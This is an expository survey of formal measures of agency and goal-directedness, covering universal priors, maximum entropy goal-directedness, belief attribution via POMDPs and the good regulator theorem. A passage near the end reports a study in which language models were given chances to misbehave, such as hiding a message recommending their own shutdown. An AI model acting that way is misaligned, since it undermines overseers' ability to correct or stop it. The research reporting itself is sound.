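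The choice of programming language is part of that bias, since an idea that takes ten bits to express in one language may take a thousand in another. The invariance theorem limits this effect. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a string's shortest descriptions differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the string.

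How reassuring this is depends on the size of the constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) acknowledges that it may be large but treats it as irrelevant for long enough strings. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* maintains that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable languages, while *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) warns that it can be arbitrarily large in practice. In the gridworld, a choice among four actions carries two bits, so even the 100-step random path carries only 200. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language is much longer than that, so the theorem would not stop two observers from reaching opposite verdicts on records this short.

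Prediction needs only the right program, but sorting agents from devices needs the two mixtures to stay different. This is a problem because any agent can be rewritten as a device, by the same kind of argument that proves the invariance theorem. One possible device is a planner, a program that takes a utility function, works out the best action and performs it. Putting the planner in front of an agent's utility function gives a device that behaves as the agent does. If the planner takes *c* bits, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c to one, however long the observer watches.

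For a long planner this ceiling is too high to matter. But *c* depends on the language. In a language where planning is a built-in command, the planner might take three bits, and the probability of "agent" could never exceed 8/9, even after a million perfect steps. Shah's matching function allows a similar translation in the other direction, so any deterministic device can be described as an agent. The observer's bias about whether to call the system an agent can therefore last forever, even though their bias about what will happen next fades with evidence.

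Imperfect agents face another disadvantage in the test because the agent mixture treats their errors as random, while real mistakes tend to follow patterns. A mediocre chess player regularly falls for the same traps but rarely gives away a queen for nothing. Suppose a system with four actions takes the single best one 90% of the time and errs in a regular way otherwise. Treating its errors as random adds about 0.63 bits of log loss per step, or 630 bits over a thousand steps. A device that consists of a planner and a rule for the mistakes is penalized for the complexity of both only once, so with enough data the test favors it, even if everyone would say that the system is trying to reach its goal. The agent mixture could predict equally well if it allowed every utility function, but only by including goals that reward the mistakes.

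Orseau and colleagues also suggest a universal prior for goals, which would amount to "inverting" AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that acts as well as possible given a universal prior over all computable environments, and inverting it means inferring which rewards such an agent would be pursuing. The observer must also choose a language for the supposed agent's beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. A predictor with a bad prior corrects its errors as they appear, but an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would reveal its mistake. Requiring the language to have a short interpreter in some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference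 language, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out.

### Charging for computing time

The planner makes a good device only because the universal prior doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. In Go, for example, a program that finds perfect moves by trying every possible continuation is short, since it needs little more than the rules of the game. The universal prior therefore gives it a high weight as a device, even though no computer could ever finish running it.

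Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which he proposed in 2002, also penalises slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant in which a program *p* that prints the record in *t* steps gets the weight

2^(−length of p) / t.

Doubling the running time thus carries the same penalty as adding one bit to the program. A planner that tries every sequence of 40 moves with four options each needs at least 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ steps, so its time penalty is at least 80 bits. For go the penalty would be far larger. The device mixture still contains AlphaGo's policy network, which runs quickly but is penalized for its long list of weights. The agent description avoids both penalties because the test supplies it with the best actions. The time penalty therefore restores the contrast between agents and devices wherever planning is hard. In a small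 grid that a program can solve in a million steps, planning is easy and the penalty is only about 20 bits.

Orseau and colleagues recognise that this repair may make everything look like an agent. If devices are penalised for computation and agents aren't, any device can be rewritten as an agent that plans without penalty. They compensate by penalising goals more heavily, for example with a prior of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length of the utility function in bits. They don't derive the factor of two. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which compares its own measure with this one, writes the weight as 2^(−λℓ(u)) for some constant λ, which makes it clear that the observer has to choose a number.

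The choice of penalty affects complex goals much more than simple ones. Doubling it adds 10 bits to the penalty on a 10-bit goal and 500 bits to the penalty on a 500-bit goal. A larger penalty suppresses matching functions, which are about as long as the behaviour they copy, but it also counts against a system that really does pursue something complicated. The test may need a very long record of such a system's behaviour before it classifies it as an agent.

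The speed prior also has a narrower guarantee than the universal prior. Filan and colleagues prove that their version makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence if some program can compute the sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length. Solomonoff's mixture has no such restriction, but no program can compute it exactly. The speed prior is computable, but Filan and colleagues establish only a doubly exponential upper limit on the time their version needs, and they prove that polynomial time is not enough. Orseau and colleagues used neither prior in the gridworld, where they chose the four goals and the 24 contexts by hand.

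## A measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour

The agent-device test compares goals with devices, so its result depends on what the observer expects of devices. MacDermott and colleagues leave devices out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than uniform guessing does. MEG gives a number instead of sorting systems into two classes, which fits Dennett's refusal to draw a sharp line between mechanisms and systems with goals.

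The observer starts with a causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For a mouse that may find cheese on its left or right, the model has three variables: the side the cheese is on, the direction the mouse takes, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer then picks a variable that might be a decision, here the direction, and a utility function that might explain it.

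### Turning a goal into a prediction

A utility function ranks the mouse's options but does not say how often a fallible mouse will take the better one. Orseau and colleagues filled this gap with an error rate that made all mistakes equally likely. MEG fills it with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and is highest when all options are equally likely. For every average utility that some policy could attain, the observer takes the most random policy that attains it, and so assumes nothing about the system except how successful it is. From this set the observer picks the policy that best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtracts the score of a uniform guess:

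MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum runs over the most random policies π\* for the utility function U. The sum runs over the system's decisions, *s* is what the system observes before making decision *d*, and *n* is the number of options it has. E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces.

For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

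π\*(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]), summed over all options d′.

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the policy chooses the best option. When β is zero, the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best option more often. When β is negative, it favours the worst option. Trying every level of success therefore means trying every value of β. In tasks with many steps, the formula is the same, except that the value of an option also includes what can follow from it.

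As a result, serious mistakes get a lower probability than minor ones. This fits the mediocre chess player, who falls for traps but rarely gives away a queen, better than a fixed error rate does. But MEG still cannot represent a player who falls for the same trap every time.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, and getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Under the formula, the probability of going to the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a uniform guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. For a mouse that never misses, the best β is infinite, the prediction is perfect and the MEG is 0.69. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

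| Probability of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first. A mouse that is right six times out of ten has hardly distinguished itself from a coin.

### Three properties and a theorem

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. With β fixed at 1, a perfect mouse's choices would get an average log probability of −0.13 if cheese is worth 1 and −0.018 if it is worth 2, even though the mouse behaves the same way in both cases. MEG avoids this because β halves when the utilities double.

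The number can also be negative, which explains the top row of the table. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times out of five scores as high as one that seeks it equally often. The paper defends this result because both records are unlikely to be accidents, but suggests the option of giving the score a minus sign when the system does worse than chance.

The score provably lies between zero and the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. A policy that chooses uniformly scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. The mouse with one choice between two sides can't score more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while a system that makes ten choices among four directions can reach 13.9. As with the agent-device test, a longer task provides more evidence, so a higher score in a bigger maze need not mean that the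 mouse is more goal-directed.

The third result is that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the weather, every policy does equally well on a utility function about the weather. The most random of these policies picks actions uniformly, so it predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than uniform guessing.

Another theorem applies when a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate state, and an observer who knows this state learns nothing more about the outcome from the decision. The system's score for the intermediate state, allowing any utility function over it, is then at least as high as its score for the outcome. The proof gives each intermediate state the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. For example, suppose a mouse in a cage can press a lever that releases cheese nine times out of ten, nothing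 else releases cheese, and cheese is worth 1. Pressing the lever is then worth 0.9. Every policy earns the same average utility whether we assign utility to the cheese or to the lever press, so we cannot tell from the mouse's behaviour in this cage whether it wants the cheese or simply likes pressing levers.

The condition about information is essential. Suppose someone opens an umbrella only on rainy days, and it rains on half of all days. A utility for staying dry predicts the open umbrella perfectly on rainy days and is indifferent to it on dry ones, so it scores half of ln 2, or about 0.35. A utility for having the umbrella open regardless of weather does not help predict this person's behaviour, so it scores zero. A means can be mistaken for an end only when the system pursues it in all circumstances.

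MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an observer does not have to look arbitrarily far ahead. Under the theorem's condition, a system with a goal for next week also appears to have one for tomorrow. But for the same reason, a high score for tomorrow's state does not show what the system would do if someone disconnected the lever from the cheese.

### CliffWorld

The paper tests the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and the wind has a 0.3 probability of carrying the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. For each policy, the researchers calculated MEG for this reward function and also searched for the utility function over squares that gave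 the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent the candidates.

One experiment used policies that usually chose the best move but sometimes moved at random. Both scores fell towards zero as the share of random moves rose.

| Share of random moves | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
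| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The direction is as expected, since a uniform policy looks directed at nothing. The size of the gap between the columns is more surprising. A policy without random moves scored 37.8 for the actual reward with a one-square goal, so making one move in ten random appears to remove most of the score. A likely reason is that the random moves ignore the cliff. Under MEG, a system that does well should avoid a loss of 10 much more carefully than a loss of 1, but this policy steps off the edge as readily as it takes a harmless wrong turn. The search can find a utility function that penalises the cliff less. If this is right, the first column depends on what kind of mistakes the policy makes as well as how strongly it aims at the goal.

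In the other experiment the policies were optimal, and the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward roughly halved, although it rose a little at the last step. When more policies succeed, success is weaker evidence of aiming. The other score stayed high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits the same moves, and because few policies do well by it, doing well by it is stronger evidence. (In the first row the search found a lower score than the actual reward gets. The search can settle on a utility function that isn't the best one, so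 it only ever gives a lower bound.)

This result is awkward for anyone who wants to know what a system is after. The researchers knew the reward for which the policy was optimal, but the measure gave a higher score to a narrower goal that nobody had set. If someone blocked the nearest goal squares, an agent that wanted to reach any goal square would go to another one, while an agent with the narrower goal would have no reason to.

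### How the variables decide the score

The choice of variables matters most in the calculation. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when utility is defined over its own actions, which is the triviality problem again. MacDermott and colleagues respond by defining utility over other variables, such as the states of the world. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

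Leaving the actions out of the utility function doesn't remove the triviality if the states keep a complete record of the actions. For the system that moved L, R, R along a line, if utility may depend only on the final position and is highest at +1, three of the eight sequences are equally good. The most random policy that always succeeds gives each of them a probability of 1/3, so the score is ln(1/3) − ln(1/8) = 0.98. If utility may depend on the position after every step, the positions −1, 0 and +1 determine all three moves, so a function that rewards exactly those positions gives the maximum score of 2.08. A matching function would give the same score for any of the other seven sequences.

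An observer can also choose too few variables, and if these leave out what a system pursues, its score may be close to zero. The paper therefore treats a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and a low score does not show that the system has no goal.

Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores. Suppose two mice behave alike everywhere except at the first junction of a maze. One turns into a corridor where both would run straight to the cheese, and the other into a corridor where both would wander at random. The average in the formula covers only the situations a policy reaches, so the first mouse scores high and the second close to zero. An engineer who tested the second mouse would wrongly conclude that it doesn't seek cheese, when it would run straight to the cheese if placed in the other corridor. The paper suggests calculating the score under interventions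 too, but leaves this to future work.

Leaving out devices has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. For the system that moved straight up to a balloon, the goal of reaching the balloon predicts the path much better than uniform guessing does. All of that improvement counts towards the MEG score for that goal, no matter how well "it always goes up" predicts the same path. The definition also allows an observer to treat the direction of a rolling ball as a decision with two options, and the ball then gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards low places. A high MEG score shows that behaviour is far from random in a way that favours some outcome. Dennett's lectern failed a harder test, because giving it a goal predicts its behaviour no better than a description without one.

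The measure is also hard to apply. It requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, because a record of past behaviour does not show what other policies would have achieved. The calculation may also be intractable in large environments.

### Stones, black holes and kinds of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard direct several of their objections at MEG, and some have simple answers. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where no strategy is better than any other and wandering about looks the same as pursuing cheese. They object that any agent is then goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of zero. They concede this in a footnote and reply that zero is also the highest possible value here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that none of the behaviours is goal-directed at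 all by this measure.

The example shows that MEG, like the gridworld version of the agent-device test, does not allow for false beliefs. A mouse that systematically searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores zero.

The two philosophers acknowledge that a stone in place of the mouse is less of a problem. A stone has only one option, so its score is log 1 − log 1 = 0. They consider a black hole harder, because the mouse has real options but ends up in the hole whichever it takes. They argue that whether the mouse "affects" the outcome depends on how one formalizes the situation. The calculation doesn't depend on whether it does, however. If every policy earns the same utility, the most random one is uniform guessing and the score is zero, even if the diagram has an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate. An observer can get a positive score only by adding a variable on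 which the options differ, such as the route into the hole, which changes the candidate goal.

Their objection about granularity, that one path through the maze fits many different desires, is stronger. They ask, for example, whether buffalo cheese or the legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the desire. If two candidate goals imply the same moves in every situation observed, MEG gives them the same score. When the moves differ, the narrower goal may score higher, as CliffWorld shows. An experimenter can answer some of these questions by swapping the cheese for another piece and watching what happens, as Rajcic and Søgaard suggest in passing. No finite series of swaps excludes every alternative, but an engineer only needs to distinguish goals that would lead to different behaviour where the system will be used.

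They also put two mice in the grid, each of which observes the other's decision while both decide simultaneously. The diagram then contains a loop, and the usual methods for causal models fail. This is partly a problem with the example, since neither mouse can react to a decision that the other is still making. If each reacts to the other's previous move, the loop disappears. An observer can then treat one mouse's policy as part of the other's environment and calculate MEG as before. The result holds only while the policy treated as environment stays the same, which matters for agents that learn from one another. Working out what two perfectly rational mice would do quickly becomes intractable, but that is a harder problem than measuring how goal-directed a given mouse is.

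Besides criticising behavioural measures, Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be read from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. In each task the network had to separate two clouds of points, whose positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained further classifiers, both linear and nonlinear, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because too many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

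The experiment cannot support a conclusion that broad. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on points from both tasks and see which ones it sorts correctly. If a network trained on one task fails on the other, the weights contain the information that the classifiers missed. That information is also particularly hard to find in raw weights. In a two-layer linear network, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the other leaves every output unchanged, and infinitely many other changes do the same. A classifier would have to learn to ignore all of them from at most 1,000 examples.

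It is also doubtful that these networks have goals in the relevant sense, since they sort points and have no further effect on anything. The classifiers failed to detect which data a network had been trained on. This gives some reason not to expect to find a goal by inspecting a list of weights, but it is little evidence about the activations of a large model, the numbers it computes while working on a particular input.

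In reply to the claim that goal-directedness depends on the observer, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because its user has to state the candidate goals. However, a high score shows only that some goal fits, not that this goal is the system's own. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept much of this. They are open to using such measures as practical tools if the assumptions are explicit, but they prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations for features such as persistence. An observer recording persistence, though, still has to decide what the agent is persisting in.

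### Willingness and capability in language models

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, an early attempt to apply such a measure to language models, compares two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, on the theory that a policy must look further ahead to do well on them.

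Nobody can list all the policies of a language model, so Xu and Rivera, who wrote the paper, trained a classifier. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word) and others from only one random token per text. The classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations, and it also worked on copies trained on another set of problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens between the two groups, as the theory predicts. Xu and Rivera present these results as preliminary. The classifier detects a method of training, and it isn't obvious that this method teaches a model to look further ahead, because a model that gets a signal from one token in a text is still learning to predict the next token.

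The most direct measurement starts from a goal that the experimenter has set. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with capability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell gets a low MEG however much it wants the cheese. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

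GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks that are 6, 8, 9 and 10 centimetres high. Random pairs average 16.5 centimetres. If the model measures well enough to average 18.5 but its towers average 17.5, its score is (17.5 − 16.5) / (18.5 − 16.5) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can score 1 without ever building the tallest tower, as long as its towers average as high as its measuring skill allows.

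It is hard to know what a model would achieve if it made full use of a capability, so the researchers tested each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10% each time. They first asked it only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the towers despite random disturbances and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, or doing all of this together.

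In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

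The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test of how often they would rebuild a tower that kept falling. This suggests the score reflects something stable about a model, although all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The researchers couldn't evaluate models trained for extended reasoning because those models often invented the environment's replies, so the results may not carry over to later systems.

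Calling the shortfall unwillingness also assumes that the model sees how the parts of the task fit together, and that a short task demands less commitment than a long one. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models competing aims, such as keeping answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those aims very effectively. The score shows how far a model applies itself to the goal in its instructions, but it does not measure the pursuit of any other goal the model has, which may matter more for safety.

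*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses a related confusion, between lacking a goal and being wrong about the world. The researchers tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could reach a goal square in a grid written out as text. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. It always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys in games are worth having.

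They then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, as a map of how the model represented its surroundings. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Those moves would reflect a false belief, like the searching mouse's. But the percentage is hard to interpret on its own. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square, so many wrong moves would be right on even an arbitrary wrong map. The model's moves also fit the real grid better overall than they fit the map, and altering the activations did not reliably change what the model did.

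In the grid experiment, the model was given its goal, whereas *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for signs of goals that nobody assigned. The researchers gave 23 language models opportunities to do things people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. Across 11 settings and more than 600,000 runs, they independently varied 12 features of the situation. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that acts to bring about an outcome. Examples are whether the model's goals conflicted with those of the people around it and whether the action would work. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and explicit instructions not to misbehave.

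Varying the situation is useful for the same reason that perturbations were useful for telling goals apart. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may care little about survival, or it may avoid meddling with procedures people have set up. Changing whether interference would succeed helps to separate these explanations, but counting how often the model interferes does not.

Strategic and non-strategic features predicted the models' behaviour about equally well. More capable models were not more strategic overall, but there was some evidence that they reacted more strongly to goal conflicts. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their division of the features as a judgement call, and it affects the result. For example, they class an instruction not to misbehave as non-strategic, although a system whose goal is to follow instructions would respond strongly to it.

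## Reading a machine's internal states as beliefs and goals

An observer who knows exactly how a machine works can't predict it any better, but can still ask whether its workings can be described in terms of beliefs and goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use this question to define an agent. They check whether they can assign a belief to each of the machine's internal states so that the machine updates its beliefs correctly and acts rationally on them, rather than comparing how well different stances predict its behavior.

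At each step the machine produces an output that depends only on its current state, then receives an input and moves to a new state. The observer pairs the machine with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem set in a world whose state is hidden from whoever acts in it. Each action affects how the hidden state changes, and the world then produces an observation. The reward depends on the hidden state and the action. Solving the problem means maximizing expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The world and the rewards are part of the observer's interpretation and need not exist outside it.

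An interpretation map ψ links the two by giving each internal state *m* a probability distribution over hidden states, which is the belief the machine supposedly has in that state. Biehl and Virgo impose one condition on beliefs and one on actions. Suppose the machine is in state *m*, produces output *a*, receives input *i* and moves to state *m′*. Let κ(h′, i | h, a) be the probability, according to the decision problem, that action *a* takes the world from *h* to *h′* and produces observation *i*. The belief condition is

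ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m) / Σ κ(h″, i | h, a) ψ(h | m),

where the upper sum runs over *h* and the lower one over *h* and *h″*. This is Bayes's rule, so the belief in the new state has to be the one that a perfect reasoner would reach from the old belief and the input. (If the input was impossible according to the old belief, the condition demands nothing.) The action condition is that the output in every state *m* is the best action for someone who holds the belief ψ(m).

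### An awning with two states

An invented machine illustrates what the conditions require. It controls the awning over a terrace and has two states, W and D. Every hour a rain sensor sends it "wet" or "dry". "Wet" puts it in W and "dry" puts it in D, whichever state it was in before. The machine extends the awning in W and retracts it in D.

Suppose it rains in half of all hours, independently of earlier weather, and the sensor is right nine times out of ten. The awning earns one point for each hour it is extended in rain or retracted in dry weather. Let W stand for a belief of 0.9 that it is raining and D for a belief of 0.1. The probability of rain with a "wet" reading is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of dry weather with a "wet" reading is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Bayes's rule therefore gives a belief of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 after "wet" and, by symmetry, 0.1 after "dry", which match the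 beliefs assigned to W and D. Extending the awning in W earns 0.9 points on average and retracting it earns 0.1, while in D the figures are reversed. The awning can't change the weather, so the best action for this hour is also the best in the long run, and both conditions hold.

Many other interpretations fail. If rain tended to last from one hour to the next, a machine that read "wet" twice should be surer of rain than one that read "dry" and then "wet". Both sequences leave the machine in W, and a map can assign only one belief to W, so no map would satisfy the belief condition. The action condition also rules out some goals. Suppose an agent lost 20 points for leaving the awning in during rain and one point for leaving it out in dry weather. In D, it would lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 points on average by retracting the awning and 0.9 by extending it, so a rational agent with that goal would never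 retract it.

But the same machine also fits a story in which everything is the other way round.

| | Shelter from rain | Shade from sun |
|---|---|---|
| How often the sensor is right | 9 times in 10 | 1 time in 10 |
| Belief in rain after "wet" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Belief in rain after "dry" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The awning should be out | when it rains | when it is dry |

In the right-hand column the machine believes that its sensor is almost always wrong and wants to shade the terrace in dry weather. Both conditions hold as before. No experiment on the machine itself could give evidence for one column over the other, because both imply the same output after every possible sequence of inputs.

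Shah's matching trick also works here. An observer can treat a copy of the machine's own states as the hidden world, let that world change as the machine does, and award a point whenever the output is the one the machine produces in that state. Every machine whose states change deterministically meets both conditions under this interpretation.

### Consistent without being correct

The belief condition refers only to the world in the decision problem, not to the machine's real surroundings. Biehl and Virgo emphasise that an agent's beliefs must be consistent but may be false. Their definition can therefore handle cases that the gridworld test and MEG cannot. The delivery drone with the bad map can count as an agent that wants to reach the customer, and the mouse in the empty maze as one that wrongly believes there is cheese. The free energy principle, a related theory from neuroscience, also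 treats internal states as beliefs. But in its original form, as Biehl and Virgo describe it, it derives the model from the system's actual environment, so the model always matches that environment.

Biehl and Virgo use a problem that Sondik solved in 1978, with two hidden states and two actions, to show that machines can meet the conditions in a less obvious case. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of one of the hidden states. The machine takes one action when this number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above. Its states need not be probabilities, though, since the map can also assign the same belief to many physical states.

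The drawback of this precision is that the reasoning has to be perfect. A machine that approximates Bayes's rule fails the belief condition, and the mediocre chess player fails the action condition for the goal of winning. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that knowing what happens inside a system at the physical level is a strong assumption, and they don't claim that their commitments are realistic for living organisms.

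### Belief and desire in one package

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop the internal states and interpret only a system's outward behaviour. They assume a theorist knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do after inputs it has never received. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the definitions and proofs.

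McGregor and colleagues use the idea of a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that emits a success signal as well as the usual observations. The system can't see this signal, but its supposed goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once. If the system's policy does this as well as any policy could, the theorist may attribute the teleo-environment to the system as its state of mind. The attribution covers beliefs, because it describes how the system takes the world to work, and desires, because it specifies what counts as success. The awning example shows why McGregor and colleagues, like Dennett, treat beliefs and desires together.

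A goal of succeeding at least once complicates the ordinary Bayesian updating we would otherwise expect in the attributed state of mind as the system acts and observes. For example, a castaway has two flares and wants a ship to see at least one of them. The first, already fired, had a 0.9 chance of being seen. If a ship saw it, that ship is to the north. If none did, the only ship within sight is to the south. The castaway can't tell which happened and has one flare left.

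By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the ship is probably to the north. But if it is, the first flare has already succeeded, so firing north again would leave the overall chance of rescue at 0.9, while firing south would raise it to 1. The castaway should therefore act as if the first flare had certainly failed. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", in which the attributed beliefs update on the actions, the observations, and the assumption that success has not yet occurred, even if it has.

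They prove that this rule always works for an optimal policy. If it failed, there would be a better continuation after some possible exchange with the environment. Changing the policy to follow that continuation after that exchange, while leaving the rest unchanged, would raise the overall chance of success, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

An observer who dislikes the odd rule can avoid it by changing the attribution. McGregor and colleagues show how to alter any teleo-environment so that success can occur only once, without changing any policy's chance of success. For the castaway, a second sighting from the north then doesn't count as a success. Ordinary updating still gives a probability of 0.9 that the ship is to the north, but only firing south can produce a success. The castaway's behaviour is optimal under both the original attribution, which includes a distorted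 belief, and the new one, which has a more complicated goal instead.

Grafting can fail when a system's memory is limited, because remembering where the new continuation starts may take more memory than the system has. A classic puzzle, the absent-minded driver, illustrates this. In a simple version, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Always leaving and never leaving both fail. Leaving at each exit with probability ½ succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. After passing one exit, a driver with correctly updated beliefs would leave at the next for certain, but this driver still leaves with probability ½. So no state of mind that updates by the value-laden rule fits this policy, even though it is optimal for the driver.

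### Every deterministic system can have a goal

For any deterministic behaviour, there is a teleo-environment for which that behaviour is the only best one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* constructs one by making success permanently impossible once the system departs from its actual behaviour. For example, a coin flip at each step could give the system a new chance of success until it departs. Random behaviour can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of other policies and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well. A random system still has some permissible attribution, because every policy is equally good if success is impossible from the start.

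McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' attempt to distinguish agents from devices by their behaviour. It does rule out finding a kind of behaviour that only agents show. It is a weaker objection to a test that gives each goal a prior probability, because the test can give a complete script of the system's actions a prior as low as that of Shah's matching function.

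McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions or show that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and computation might provide a standard for these comparisons. The framework also does not capture how a system represents what it believes. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but a teleo-environment cannot distinguish the two beliefs because they are true in exactly the same situations.

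### What a good regulator must believe

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that keeps some outcome steady. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem for the simplest regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Each must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, roughly a simplified copy whose state is determined by the system's state. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state.

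*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem falls short of their paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", because it doesn't cover regulators that are more complicated than they need to be. Research on artificial life has also produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. The paper changes what it means to have a model and proves a different theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that see only part of their surroundings.

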